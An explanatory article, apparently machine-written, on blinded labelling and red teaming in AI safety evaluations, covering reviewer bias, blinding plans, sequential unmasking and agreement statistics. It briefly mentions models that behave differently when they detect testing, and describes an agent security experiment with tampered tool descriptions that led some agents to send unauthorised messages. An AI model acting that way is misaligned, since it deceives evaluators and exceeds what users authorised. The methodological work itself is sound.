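# Red teaming and blinded labelling in AI safety evaluation

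## How knowing the expected answer biases a reviewer

Red teaming and blinded labelling are two precautions used in AI safety testing. Developers, public institutes and independent researchers test a model by sending it requests, collecting its outputs and judging which are acceptable. The reviewers who judge the outputs often know in advance which verdict their organisation hopes for. Blinded labelling keeps that knowledge from them until they have recorded their verdicts. Red teaming gives people the job of finding faults.

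In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot which household cleaning products are dangerous to mix. The chatbot names a pair, mentions that they give off a toxic gas, and adds a warning. A reader could take the answer as safety advice or as a recipe. A reviewer at the developer opens it in a file named with the version number of the new model, which her colleagues have spent months making safer. She notices the warning and marks the answer "safe". A second reviewer gets the same text without a file name, in a batch that mixes old and new models. He notices the named pair and marks it "unsafe". The written policy allows both readings, so neither reviewer was careless. But the first reviewer settled a doubtful case by where the answer came from, which has no bearing on whether it is dangerous.

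### Terms

A reviewer is any person or program that judges a model's output, a whole model or an evaluation result. The reviewer's verdict on an item is its label. To score a model, a reviewer or a safety filter (a classifier that blocks or flags harmful requests and outputs), evaluators compare labels with a reference label, which they treat as correct. Many papers call the reference label ground truth, although another reviewer usually wrote it. A known answer is anything that reveals to a reviewer which verdict somebody expects. It can be the model's name, an earlier label or a safety filter's decision. Blinding means withholding the known answer until the reviewer has recorded a verdict. The word comes from clinical trials, where it means keeping participants, clinicians and researchers from knowing who received which treatment, according to *Blinding outcome assessors in randomised controlled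 trials of psychological interventions* (2026).

A red team is a group that looks for failures in a system by acting as an adversary would. The term dates from the early 1960s, when the RAND Corporation, a think tank, ran Cold War simulations for the American military in which red stood for the Soviet Union and blue for the United States. Intelligence agencies, airport security, and companies that wanted their defences tested against break-ins adopted the practice, followed by testers of language models.

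A false positive is a harmless item, or a sound model, that a reviewer or filter marks as harmful. A false negative is a harmful item, or a faulty model, that passes as harmless. Reviewers can usually reduce one kind of error only by making more of the other. *Shifting decision thresholds can undermine the probative value and legal utility of forensic pattern-matching evidence* (2023) treats a forensic examiner's work as a signal detection problem in which matching and non-matching items overlap in how similar they look. The examiner sets a threshold somewhere in the overlap, and its position determines the ratio between the two kinds of error.

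The same statistical model applies to labelling AI outputs. Suppose a reviewer's impression of harmfulness averages 0 for harmless outputs and 2 for harmful ones, with a standard deviation of 1 in each case, and the reviewer marks anything above 1 as unsafe. The reviewer then flags 16% of the harmless outputs and misses 16% of the harmful ones. If the reviewer is slightly more lenient when they see the new model's name, and the threshold rises to 1.5, false positives fall to 7% and false negatives rise to 31%. If both models produce 20% harmful outputs, the reviewer will label 30% of the old model's outputs unsafe but only 19% of the new one's. The developer would then report that unsafe outputs had fallen by about a third, when only the reviewer's threshold had changed.

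### Where the known answer gets in

An evaluation has roughly five stages, and labelling is only the most obvious one that knowing the expected answer can bias. The first stage is choosing the prompts. Evaluators who know that the new model has had extra training against medical misinformation are likely to write many prompts about it, and the model will do well on them. Or they try out a draft set, see the new model fail a dozen prompts, and decide that those prompts were poorly worded. They may have been, but nobody checked the wording of the prompts that the model passed.

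Expectations can also bias the person who produces the outputs. A model can give different answers to the same prompt on different runs, so the results depend on the number of runs, the settings and the treatment of failed runs. Someone who expects the new model to be safer may dismiss an alarming answer from it as a glitch and run the prompt again, but accept the same answer from the old model as typical. A red team that has heard that a model is safe may likewise stop searching too soon.

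Labellers can learn the expected answer from a file name, a column showing a colleague's verdict, a flag from the safety filter, or the order of the batch. Knowing the expected answer can also bias scoring, because someone has to decide how to treat answers marked "unclear" and whether a partial refusal counts as a refusal. Reference labels are especially vulnerable. If the person who wrote them could see the filter's decisions, the filter's score will partly measure its agreement with its own decisions. Bias can also affect which metric the summary reports and which surprising numbers are checked again. Blinding the labellers does not remove bias from prompts chosen earlier by a colleague who knew the expected answers.

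### Expectation, anchoring, interest and selective checking

*Biased and Biasing* (2025), an analysis of the courts and the police, distinguishes eight sources of bias and groups them by whether they lie in the case, in the person handling it, or in neither. This grouping is also useful for AI evaluations, because blinding removes information about a case but doesn't remove the biases that lie in the reviewer.

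A reviewer who believes that the new model is safer reads its ambiguous outputs charitably, even if she has no stake in the outcome. Her belief can be useful information, because if the new model really is safer, a doubtful output from it is more likely to be harmless than the same text from the old model. But the evaluation exists to find out whether the model is safer. If her belief influences the labels and an organisation then cites those labels in support of the belief, the reviewer and the organisation have counted the same evidence twice.

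Anchoring is the tendency of an earlier verdict to influence a later one. The evidence here comes from forensic laboratories, where fingerprint examiners who learned of an erroneous match in a previous evaluation were likely to change their own earlier finding of a match to "no match" or "cannot decide", according to *The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* (2025). In an AI evaluation, the anchor is usually the first reviewer's label, which the second reviewer can see. The organisers believe they have two opinions on each item when they have something closer to one, and the resulting high agreement will reassure them.

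A reviewer or their employer may have an interest in the verdict. A launch date, a bonus or the reviewer's standing with colleagues who built the model may depend on it. Interest can also favour finding faults, as when a tester's pay depends on the number found. Conscientious people sometimes overcorrect and judge their own side too harshly, so subtracting a fixed amount from an interested reviewer's results does not reliably remove the bias. Blinding helps to a degree, since reviewers cannot favour a model they cannot identify, but it does not help if the interested party also chooses the prompts or writes the summary.

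Selective checking is harder to notice because each step is good practice. Suppose two models are equally bad, each giving 20 harmful answers out of 200. Blinded reviewers misjudge 10% of the harmful answers and 10% of the harmless ones, so for each model they flag 18 harmful answers and 18 harmless ones, 36 in all. The team that built the new model is disappointed, rechecks its 36 flagged answers, and correctly removes the 18 false positives. Nobody rechecks the old model's 36 flagged answers or the new model's 164 passed answers, two of which are harmful. The old model ends up with 36 answers counted as unsafe and the new one with 18, a difference due entirely to which answers were rechecked. The remedy is a rechecking rule that applies to both models and to passed as well as flagged answers.

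Two other faults in safety evaluations do not come from the reviewer. A model may have seen the test questions during training, so that its score overstates how well it would handle new ones; the usual defence is to keep the test prompts hidden. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently than it does in ordinary use. In both cases the outputs are unrepresentative before the reviewer sees them, so the evaluation would mislead even if a perfectly blinded reviewer labelled them correctly. Relabelling the stored outputs under blinding is an easy way to distinguish these faults from reviewer bias. If the score shifts by more than ordinary disagreement between reviewers can explain, knowledge of the expected answer is the likely cause, because the other two faults affect the outputs, which relabelling does not change.

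### Two assessors, the same patients

Apart from experiments on people who rate AI outputs, the most extensive measurements of reviewer bias come from medicine, where assessors often have to judge whether a wound has healed or a patient's angina has eased. In the most direct design, two assessors judge the same patients, but only one assessor knows who received the new treatment. In *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes*, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2012) searched for randomised trials that used this design for a yes-or-no outcome, and obtained usable data from 21 trials with 4,391 patients.

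For each trial they calculated an odds ratio twice, once from each assessor's verdicts. The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of successes, and the odds ratio divides the odds in the treated group by those in the control group, so that a value below 1 favours the treatment. They then compared the two results:

ratio of odds ratios = (odds ratio from unblinded assessors) / (odds ratio from blinded assessors)

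A value below 1 means that unblinded assessors saw more benefit than blinded ones. The pooled value across the 21 trials was 0.64 (95% confidence interval 0.43 to 0.96), so unblinded assessors exaggerated the odds ratio by 36% on average.

In the 12 trials with data on agreement, the two assessors gave the same verdict on a median of 78% of patients, and changing the verdict on a median of 3% of patients per trial would have cancelled the bias. Suppose blinded reviewers in an AI evaluation mark 20 of 100 outputs from an old model as unsafe and 15 of 100 from a new one, an odds ratio of (15/85)/(20/80), or 0.71. If an informed reviewer passes five more of the new model's borderline outputs, the odds ratio drops to (10/90)/(20/80), or 0.44. That is an exaggeration of 37%, although the informed and blinded labels agree on 195 of 200 outputs. High agreement between reviewers is therefore poor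 evidence that none of them is biased.

Hróbjartsson and colleagues also found that unblinded assessors recorded 35% fewer failures than blinded assessors in the treated groups, but only 18% fewer in the control groups. The unblinded assessors were more lenient towards the treatment under study, which distorts a comparison more than equal leniency towards both groups would.

Ratios in individual trials varied widely around the average, from 0.02 to 14.4, so in some trials the unblinded assessors were the more pessimistic ones. Every trial had at least one possible confounder, such as a nurse judging in one condition and a physician in the other. The study also found little evidence that one can predict which assessors will be biased. Neither the subjectivity of the outcome nor the assessor's involvement in the trial, a rough proxy for interest, had a statistically significant association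 with the size of the bias, but with 21 trials the study could have detected only a strong association.

Hróbjartsson's group repeated the comparison for outcomes on a measurement scale, such as severity scores. The unblinded assessors exaggerated the effect by 0.23 standard deviations (interval 0.06 to 0.40). *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* (Page, Higgins and colleagues, 2016) lists this result beside a similar one for outcomes that measure the time until an event.

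### A larger study that found no average effect

Eight years later, a larger study co-written by Hróbjartsson did not find the bias. *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials* (Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues, 2020) covered 142 meta-analyses with 1,153 trials, and compared blinded with unblinded trials within each meta-analysis. The analysis of assessors of subjective outcomes used 46 meta-analyses with 397 trials, about half of which had blinded the assessors. The ratio of odds ratios was 1.01 (95% credible interval 0.86 to 1.18), where a value below 1 would mean that unblinded trials reported larger treatment effects. For the most subjective outcomes, where one would most expect the bias, the estimate was 1.10, which is in the opposite direction, though the interval was wide. The researchers said they were surprised.

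Both results can hold because the studies compare different things. In the 2012 design, the patients are the same and the main difference is what the assessor knows. The 2020 design compares different trials, and those without blinding tend to differ in other ways too. Moustgaard and colleagues give an example of how this could hide a bias. Trials that imitate everyday practice, which admit a broad range of patients and have little control over whether they take the treatment, may be less likely to use blinding and may also show smaller benefits. This would offset the assessors' exaggeration and push the ratio back towards 1. They add that confounding from poor methods would more usually inflate the apparent effect of blinding, so this explanation is only a possibility.

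Assessors in a "blinded" trial may also guess the treatment midway, and published reports may misdescribe who knew what. Either would shrink the difference between the groups. Only meta-analyses containing both blinded and unblinded trials counted, which excluded fields where everyone considers blinding essential. As for the 2012 review, trials with two sets of assessors are rare, and most of those it covered had highly subjective outcomes, which makes its 36% figure doubtful for medicine as a whole. A true average exaggeration of about 10% would fit both intervals, so the two results may not conflict.

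In *The impact of blinding on trial results*, Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) reviewed 47 studies. They pooled three reviews covering 83 trials that used both blinded and unblinded assessors, and found a ratio of odds ratios of 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92) for yes-or-no outcomes. They rated the certainty of this evidence as moderate. Comparisons between different trials gave 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96), with low certainty. The most defensible reading seems to be that the bias is modest on average but sometimes large. The comparison within trials is also more relevant to AI evaluation, because a developer deciding whether to hide the model's name needs to know how that would change the labels on the same outputs.

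### Examiners who knew about the confession

Itiel Dror and colleagues tested this bias more directly in forensic science by giving fingerprint examiners prints that the same examiners had judged before, now with a story attached. The examiners were told either that the suspect had confessed, which implied a match, or that he had a verified alibi, which implied no match. They changed 17% of their earlier judgements, according to *Cognitive Bias Affects Perception and Decision-Making in Simulated Facial Recognition Searches* (2025). Some of these changes might have happened without any story, since experts do not always agree with themselves on a second viewing, so 17% is better read as an upper estimate of the story's effect.

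*The effects of contextual bias on face recognition decisions* cites a systematic review by Cooper and Meterko, which counted 29 studies in 14 forensic disciplines that found an influence of confirmation bias. This count shows that the effect is widespread, but not how large it typically is. Whether context sways an examiner depends partly on how ambiguous the material is. In AI evaluation, plainly harmful and plainly harmless outputs leave a reviewer little to decide, so a test set made up mostly of them can make blinding look unnecessary even when borderline outputs, on which two similar models are most likely to differ, would show that it is needed.

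## Deciding what to hide, from whom and until when

Before labelling starts, a team has to decide what each person may see and when, so that reviewers don't see known answers. The team writes these decisions down in a blinding plan. For example, it might use one when reviewers mark stored outputs from an old and a new version of a chatbot as "safe" or "unsafe". The same plan works if the reviewer is an LLM judge, a language model that labels the outputs of other models.

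### Writing the plan

The work starts with a list of every field attached to an item, which usually runs to more than the columns of a spreadsheet. Outputs come with file paths, timestamps, run numbers and a position in the batch, and any of these can identify the model. For each field the team asks whether a reviewer who has the written policy needs it to reach a verdict. In the chatbot evaluation the list might look like this:

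| Field | Does the verdict need it? | What the reviewer gets |
|---|---|---|
| User's request and the model's output | Yes | Full text, with any mention of the model's own name masked |
| Earlier turns of the conversation | Sometimes | Full text, after a first verdict |
| Description of the service the chatbot runs in | Sometimes | A neutral summary, after a first verdict |
| Model name and version | No | Nothing |
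| Safety filter's decision | No | Nothing |
| Another reviewer's label | No | Nothing |
| File path, date, run number | No | Nothing |

A second reviewer who sees the first reviewer's label may be less likely to disagree with it, though teams are often tempted to leave the label in because it speeds up checking. Kukucka (2022) cites a field study of bullet and cartridge comparisons by Mattijssen and colleagues, in which verifiers disagreed with the first examiner's conclusion 12.5% of the time when they knew it and 42.3% of the time when they did not. The cases in the two groups may have differed, and a disagreement does not show which examiner was right, but a gap that wide suggests that many of the informed checks added little.

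After removing the unnecessary fields, the team gives each item a random identifier and shuffles the batch. The identifier must carry no information, so the team cannot use "N-014" for an item from the new model. Someone who does not label the items keeps the key, a table that links identifiers to models.

Yao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis*, blinded the reviewers in a comparison of 21 AI-written research plans on lung cancer. Some of the AI systems could use a package of ready-made research procedures published by the researchers' employer, so the researchers had a potential bias to guard against. They removed model names, configuration details and obvious cues, assigned random identifiers, and kept the key hidden from reviewers. But the reviewers also received logs and scripts, which are hard to clear of identifying details. Yao and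 colleagues later withheld the full archive from publication because it contained file paths and traces of the platform, and they mention a need to remove anything that could compromise the blinding. They do not say whether the reviewers' copies contained such traces, and they report no check that the blinding worked.

Before labelling begins, the team also fixes the rubric (the written rules for each verdict) and the analysis. Otherwise someone can still tilt the result after unblinding, even if the labels are honest. Suppose each model produced 200 outputs. Reviewers marked 20 of the old model's outputs "unsafe" and 4 "unclear", and 16 of the new model's "unsafe" and 10 "unclear". The new model looks slightly worse if "unclear" counts as unsafe (26 against 24), but better if it counts as safe (16 against 20). Both rules are defensible, so a team that chooses between them after unblinding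 is also choosing which model looks safer.

Reviewers then record their verdicts in a form they cannot edit afterwards. If someone spots a mistake, they add a dated correction and leave the original entry in place. When labelling is complete, the key holder computes a hash of the label file (a short code that changes if anyone alters the file) and sends it to a person outside the team. The key holder releases the key only after sending the hash, and releases it for all items at once, because if it were released in batches, reviewers would learn to recognise each model in the remaining batches. The team runs the analysis it fixed in advance and reports any analysis it thought of later as exploratory.

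People other than the labellers also need blinding. Whoever settles disagreements should see neither the model's name nor which reviewer gave which label. The analyst can write the code, and even draft the conclusions, knowing the models only as "model A" and "model B". The person who runs the models usually has to know which is which, so a script should fix the number of runs and how failed runs are handled. If a reviewer finds an output that calls for urgent action, the key holder should break the blind for that item only, tell the people who have to act, and log the exception.

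Official guidance covers only part of this procedure. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* is a July 2026 best-practice document from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose members are nine countries and the European Union. The document, hosted by Singapore's AI Safety Institute, tells evaluators to use the same rubrics and graders for every model, to check graders for bias, and to validate LLM judges against human judgements on a representative sample, but it contains no advice on blinding graders. A shared grader that can see the models' names may still treat them differently, and if the human judges saw the names too, validation could confirm the bias instead of exposing it.

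The Network also recommends preregistration, which means agreeing on the approach and objectives before collecting data. It tells evaluators not to look at the final test items while they adjust their prompts, but this protects against tuning the prompts to the test, which is a different problem from the one blinding addresses. Red teaming and tests of AI agents are outside the document's scope, but the grading of model answers is central to it, so the omission of blinding matters. The Network also recommends keeping the model version and settings alongside the logs. This needs care in a blinded evaluation, where evaluators can store those details with the key.

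### Verdict first, context later

Some information is both useful and biasing, and a plan that can only show or hide a field handles it badly. Forensic scientists faced this problem after FBI examiners wrongly matched a fingerprint from the Madrid train bombing to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon. Quigley-McBride, Dror and colleagues (2022) recount in *A practical tool for information management in forensic decisions* that the examiners looked at Mayfield's prints next to the print from the scene without first analysing each in isolation. They also knew that he was on a watch list, and the verifying examiners knew what the first examiner had concluded. The examiners needed Mayfield's prints to make the comparison, but they could have waited to look at the prints side by side until they had analysed each separately.

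Dror and colleagues proposed such an order in 2015, called linear sequential unmasking. The examiner analyses the print from the scene on its own and writes down its features, and only then sees the suspect's print. According to *Cognitive and human factors in legal layperson decision making*, the procedure then restricts changes to this first analysis, and examiners document any they make. A later version extends the idea to all kinds of case information. The rule in *Biased and Biasing* is to start with the evidence itself, then prioritise information that is less biasing, more relevant and more objective.

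Quigley-McBride and colleagues designed a worksheet for deciding the order in which an examiner sees information. For each piece of information, the user notes its source and rates it from 1 to 5 for biasing power, subjectivity and irrelevance. High ratings mean that the examiner should see the information late or never. They suggest ratings of 5, 3 and 5 for a suspect's confession; 4, 3 and 5 for a colleague's opinion on the same material; and 1, 3 and 1 for the sample from the crime scene. A case manager can do the sorting so that the examiner never handles the excluded material. They did not test whether using the worksheet reduces bias, and they left open where a laboratory should set the cut-off.

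A reviewer of AI outputs can follow the same sequence. The reviewer first receives the request, the output and the policy, and records a verdict, a confidence level and the passage that decided the verdict. The form then locks. Next, the reviewer sees the earlier turns of the conversation and either confirms the verdict or enters a new one with a reason. After that, the reviewer sees the description of the service and can revise the verdict again. The reviewer never sees the model's name, the filter's decision or other reviewers' labels.

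In the invented example about dangerous cleaning products, a reviewer first marks the answer "unsafe" with low confidence. The reviewer then reads the earlier turns, where the user says they have just moved house and want to know which bottles to store apart, and changes the verdict to "safe", citing that message. If the user had instead been complaining about a neighbour and asking how to make him ill, a reviewer who had started with "safe" could have changed the verdict to "unsafe", also with a recorded reason.

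The log of changes can help the team detect a failure of blinding. Suppose that after reading the context, reviewers move 14 of the new model's outputs from "unsafe" to "safe" and only 4 of the old model's. If both models answered the same requests in the same conversations, the team should check whether something in the context revealed which outputs came from the new model. The first verdicts are still on file, so the team can report the comparison with and without context.

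Some verdicts, however, change just because the reviewer looks again. Quigley-McBride and colleagues cite a study in which fingerprint examiners who judged the same prints twice, with no new information, reached different conclusions 10% of the time. A reviewer who reconsiders a verdict within minutes will probably be more consistent, because they remember the first one. To measure how often a second look alone changes a verdict, the team can ask reviewers to reconsider some items without added context and count the changes.

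### When the harm depends on who asked

The main objection to blinding is that it can hide the context that makes an output harmful or harmless. A table of maximum drug doses is routine for a nurse on a hospital's system but may be dangerous for a user who said three messages earlier that life was not worth living. A reviewer who sees only the table will judge it, perhaps confidently, without the context needed to tell whether it was harmful. This is a sound objection to any plan that hides everything except the output.

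Forensic scientists decide what to hide by separating context that the task needs from context that it does not. *Reducing the impact of cognitive bias in decision making* (Kunkler and Roy, 2023) gives the example of clothing found in the desert months after a crime. An examiner comparing fibres needs to know where and when the clothing was found, because the sun could have faded them, but does not need to know that the suspect confessed. Similarly, someone judging whether a model's output is safe needs to see the user's earlier messages, because they change what the output means, but does not need to know the model's name.

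Sequential unmasking lets reviewers take the conversation into account in their final verdict, and comparing that with their locked first verdict shows how much difference the conversation made. This answers most of the objection, but reviewers who have committed to a verdict may be reluctant to change it, so their own first label can introduce the anchoring that blinding is meant to remove. A team can check for this by giving a separate group of reviewers the whole context at once, still without the model's name, and comparing the two groups' final verdicts.

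Context can also reveal an output's source, because earlier turns contain answers from the same model and a description of the service may fit only one product. But reviewers cannot judge some outputs without context. They cannot tell whether "Yes, that should work" is safe until they know what "that" is, so the item has to include the request from the start, and the form needs a "cannot judge yet" option. With AI agents, which carry out tasks in many steps, the item may have to be the entire record of what the agent did.

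Somebody also has to decide which context reviewers need to reach a verdict, and that person may have an interest in the answer. A developer could argue that reviewers must know about the new model's safety training to interpret its responses fairly. Kunkler and Roy advise practitioners to write down what they learned, when they learned it, whether the task needed it and why, and what effect it may have had. This record lets an outsider find a bad decision about relevance, though it does not prevent one.

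### A grader that knew the answer

Revealing the experimental condition can distort a grading program's labels too. In *Labels Are Not Endpoints*, Ahmed and Abbas (2026) audited their own earlier security experiment on AI agents with tools for reading an internal note, checking the weather and sending messages. In some runs the tool descriptions were clean, and in others the researchers had tampered with them to see whether the agent would do something unauthorised. The grading program received a flag derived from this condition and could assign the label "attack success" only when the flag was on. An agent that used two tools exactly as the user had authorised therefore got a harmless label in the clean condition and "attack success" in the tampered one. The program had passed all its software tests, one of which contained the same mistaken assumption.

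Ahmed and Abbas found that 31 "attack success" labels changed when they switched off only the flag. They then wrote a new grader with no access to the condition. The old grader had labelled 70 of the experiment's 180 distinct requests as successful attacks or attempts. Under the new rules, 58 of these were authorised, harmless completions. Three verified transfers of protected data remained, along with one case in which an agent sent an unauthorised message without protected content.

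Their diagnostic is simple enough for any automated grader. Let B be the record of what the agent did, T the condition, and f the grader. For any two conditions, the grader must satisfy

f(B, T₀) = f(B, T₁)

The evaluator swaps the condition label, keeps the rest of the record fixed and runs the grader again. If the verdict changes, the grader is using the label. An unchanged verdict does not show that the grading rules are right. The test also misses leaks where someone has already used the condition to compute a field that appears to describe behaviour.

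To check the new grader, two people independently reviewed the 96 requests it had labelled interpretable. Ahmed and Abbas withheld from them the model, the condition, the attack family, the defence, all earlier labels and the new grader's verdict. The reviewers agreed on all 96.

That result is weaker than it looks because the evidence that the reviewers were blind and worked independently comes from the researchers' own private records, which no outsider has verified. Hashes can show that nobody has changed those records since they were hashed, but not that the records were true to begin with.

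Most of the records were also easy. The new grader had put 89 of the 96 in a single class, authorised and harmless completion, and two reviewers who gave every record that label would also have agreed perfectly. Ahmed and Abbas report that the reviewers, despite agreeing with each other on every record, disagreed with the grader on four, all among the other seven. The reviewers considered the unauthorised message a successful attack, where the grader had recorded only an attempt, and they judged three supposed task failures to be structurally invalid records. Ahmed and Abbas kept the grader's verdicts because they had locked the rules in advance, but they acknowledge that this does not make those verdicts correct.

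The reviewers never saw the other 84 requests, which the grader had excluded as invalid, including all 45 from one of the four models. They therefore could not find any harmful action that the grader had wrongly excluded. Ahmed and Abbas acknowledge this limit. An outside key holder and a random sample of the excluded records would have made the review much stronger.

It is also unclear how blind the reviewers remained. All four security-relevant cases came from the same model and occurred under tampered descriptions, so a reviewer who saw an agent send an unauthorised message could reasonably infer that the description had been tampered with. In their main text, Ahmed and Abbas do not report asking the reviewers which condition they had guessed.

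### Asking reviewers to guess

Checking whether the blinding worked takes little effort. After all reviewers have locked their verdicts, and before anyone releases the key, each reviewer states which model they think produced each item, how sure they are and what gave it away. This question has to come at the end, because reviewers who expect it will start looking for clues. Reviewers should also have to name a model, since those with a fair idea may otherwise answer "don't know".

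Suppose a batch contains 100 outputs from each of two models, and reviewers name the right one 130 times out of 200, or 65%. With no information they would be right about half the time, with a standard error of

√(0.5 × 0.5 / 200) = 0.0354

The result is 0.15 above chance, or about 4.2 standard errors (0.15 / 0.0354). Luck would produce a deviation that large only a few times in 100,000, so the blinding leaked. We would expect the same result if the blinding had failed completely for 30% of the items. Reviewers would then recognise 60 of the 200 outputs for certain and guess the other 140 at random, giving an expected 60 + 70 = 130 correct guesses.

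The calculation assumes that the guesses are independent and the batch is balanced. If one reviewer made all 200 guesses, or if many outputs answer the same request, the true uncertainty is larger. If 80% of the outputs come from one model, a reviewer can score 80% by naming that model every time. Small tests prove little in either direction. For example, 13 correct guesses out of 20 is also 65%, but only 1.3 standard errors above chance, so a team that finds "no significant unblinding" in a test this small has very little evidence that the blinding worked.

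Reviewers can also use their own verdicts to guess correctly which model wrote an output. Suppose 20 of the old model's 100 outputs are unsafe and 10 of the new model's 100, and reviewers expect the new model to be safer. A reviewer who guesses "old" for every unsafe output and "new" for every safe one will be right 20 + 90 = 110 times out of 200, or 55%. These guesses rely only on the harm that the evaluation is supposed to measure, so they aren't a sign of a leak. A score of 65% is well above 55%, so here the reviewers must have had other clues.

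When reviewers guess which model wrote an output, their stated reasons help the team find the clues that identified it. If several reviewers mention a date format or a leftover header, the team can remove it and have new reviewers label the batch again. A model's characteristic style is harder to remove, because rewriting an output may change how harmful it is. If reviewers identify the model more often than chance would predict, the team can no longer cite the blinding as a reason to trust the comparison, and it should publish the guessing score next to the result. This does not show that the verdicts were biased, since a reviewer can recognise a model and still judge it fairly.

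## Having people label model outputs blind

Once a blinding plan sets out what reviewers may see, the team works in this order: it writes and pilots a rubric, samples outputs, strips identifying marks, shuffles the batch, collects independent labels, measures agreement, settles disagreements without revealing the source, and then unblinds. Changing the order can cause errors that can't be fixed later. For example, if reviewers discuss their labels before the team has measured agreement, the team can no longer find out how often they disagreed when working independently.

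### Rubric, sample and batch

A rubric has to tell reviewers exactly what they are judging, because people sometimes misread the task. In *Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability*, Oesterling, Ren and colleagues (2026) studied 350 chatbot conversations from DICES, a public dataset, each rated by the same 123 people. They fitted a short list of rules to each person's labels and compared it with rules fitted to safety experts' labels. Some raters had marked conversations unsafe because the user wrote something harmful, even though the chatbot responded safely and the task was to judge only its response. Others had marked a response unsafe when the chatbot changed the subject instead of refusing, or when it asked a friendly follow-up question about a harmful topic. The policy did not settle either case, and the experts considered both acceptable.

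The rubric should also name the people who might be harmed. In *Just a strange pic* (2025), a study of people who rated AI-generated images for safety, most raters judged the harm to themselves as smaller than the harm to others, but they had different "others" in mind. For a chatbot's answer about dangerous cleaning products, the person at risk could be the user, a child in the house, or a neighbour the user wants to poison.

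Two labels may be too few. In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?* (2026), two experts labelled the outputs of AI agents that operate a phone, where an agent can avoid doing harm just by pressing the wrong button. The experts had a separate label for incomplete, malformed or misdirected actions, so that incompetence did not count as safety. They could also flag a case as ambiguous.

In the pilot, a few reviewers label perhaps 30 outputs that will not appear in the final batch, discuss every disagreement, and rewrite the rules that caused it. The team then freezes the rubric. There is some evidence that clarifying the rules helps. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) replicated the text labelling of 14 political science papers and found that clarifying a vague set of coding rules reduced disagreement among the human coders.

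A simple random sample is the easiest to interpret, but it may contain too few unsafe outputs if they are rare, so teams often sample more heavily from topics where they expect trouble. They must then correct for the uneven sampling. Suppose 10% of a model's outputs concern medicine, and the team labels 50 medical outputs and 50 others, finding 10 unsafe in the medical group and 1 in the other. The raw rate is 11%, but the rate across all the model's outputs is 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2%, or 3.8%. *Harmful Content Is Not Enough* (2026) avoided this correction by drawing 80 answers from each of four groups, giving every answer the same 12.5% chance of inclusion.

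Refusals belong in the sample too, because dropping them will make a model that refuses often look more dangerous. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) kept all refusals and partial answers when it collected more than 82,000 harm ratings from annotators who did not know which model had responded. It also stopped annotators from rating responses to their own prompts, which matters because someone who wrote a prompt to provoke a failure has a reason to see one.

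The team then removes identifying marks, preferably by building a new file instead of hiding columns in the old one. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026), an outside annotator worked from a self-contained form that omitted the name of the experimental condition and the result of an automatic pre-filter. This made the blinding "a property of the file and not of an instruction". A reviewer who receives the full spreadsheet and is asked to ignore certain columns is blind only if they comply.

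Each reviewer should get the batch in a different random order. Reviewers tire and their standards drift, and if both saw the same order, this would affect their scores on the same outputs. For *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026), two volunteers scored the same 180 responses in different random orders and recorded the passage that supported each score. The researchers joined the two files by identifier alone and checked that the question, rubric and response matched in all 180 rows. Otherwise, a sorting error in one file would look like extensive disagreement between the reviewers.

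### Agreement beyond chance

Suppose two reviewers have independently labelled 200 outputs with these results:

| | Reviewer B: unsafe | Reviewer B: safe | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewer A: unsafe | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Reviewer A: safe | 20 | 140 | 160 |
| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

They gave the same label to 170 outputs, so their observed agreement is 0.85. But most outputs are safe, and two people who labelled at random while using "safe" most of the time would also agree often. Cohen's kappa, which dates from 1960, corrects for this:

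κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement that chance would produce if each reviewer kept their own overall rate of "unsafe" labels but assigned them at random. Reviewer A marks 20% of outputs unsafe and reviewer B marks 25%, so by chance both would say "unsafe" on 0.20 × 0.25 = 0.05 of the outputs and both would say "safe" on 0.80 × 0.75 = 0.60. That gives pₑ = 0.65 and

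κ = (0.85 − 0.65) / (1 − 0.65) = 0.57

The reviewers' kappa was 0.57, meaning they achieved 57% of the possible agreement beyond chance. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no better than chance, and a negative value means worse than chance. The cut-offs that published scales use for "moderate" or "substantial" agreement are conventions. The table of labels is often more informative. Of the 60 outputs that at least one reviewer marked unsafe, both reviewers marked only 30.

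Kappa also has a margin of error. A common approximation for its standard error is √(pₒ(1 − pₒ) / n) / (1 − pₑ), which is 0.072 here and gives a 95% interval of about 0.43 to 0.71. The true uncertainty is larger if many outputs answer the same question. To allow for this, *Locally Sound, Globally Insufficient* (2026) used a bootstrap. It recalculated agreement on 2,000 random resamples of the data, keeping all the responses to a question together in each resample.

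The main difficulty with kappa is that it depends on how common unsafe outputs are. Suppose two reviewers label another 200 outputs. They agree that 5 are unsafe and 165 are safe, and disagree on the other 30, with each reviewer marking 15 of those unsafe. Observed agreement is still 0.85, but each reviewer now marks only 10% of outputs unsafe, so pₑ is 0.82 and kappa falls to 0.17. *Beyond Majority Vote* (Cecil and Freedman, 2026) reports a similar result from asking pairs of medical experts whether passages in chatbot answers contained factual errors. The experts agreed on 81% of 114 passages. They judged that almost all the passages contained errors, and Krippendorff's alpha, a related coefficient that can handle more than two reviewers, was 0.05. If both reviewers give every item the same label, pₑ is 1 and kappa is undefined.

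Other coefficients estimate chance agreement differently. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (2026) reports Gwet's AC1 alongside kappa because one verdict was much more common than the other. For two labels, AC1 estimates chance agreement as 2q(1 − q), where q is the two reviewers' average rate of "unsafe" labels. In the examples above, AC1 is 0.77 and 0.82, so it rises slightly where kappa falls sharply. Neither coefficient is the correct one, and readers can calculate whichever they prefer if a team publishes the four counts.

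The team should calculate agreement separately for each scale, before anyone reconciles the labels. In *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked*, two annotators reached a kappa of 0.68 on a yes-or-no distinction but 0.54 on a five-level rubric for the same cases. The team should also report how often each rater chose "cannot judge". In *Dead text or binding clause?* (2026), one rater chose that option for 30% of a set of items and the other for 22%. An agreement figure covering only the items both raters judged would have hidden this difference.

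### Why reviewers should not see suggested labels

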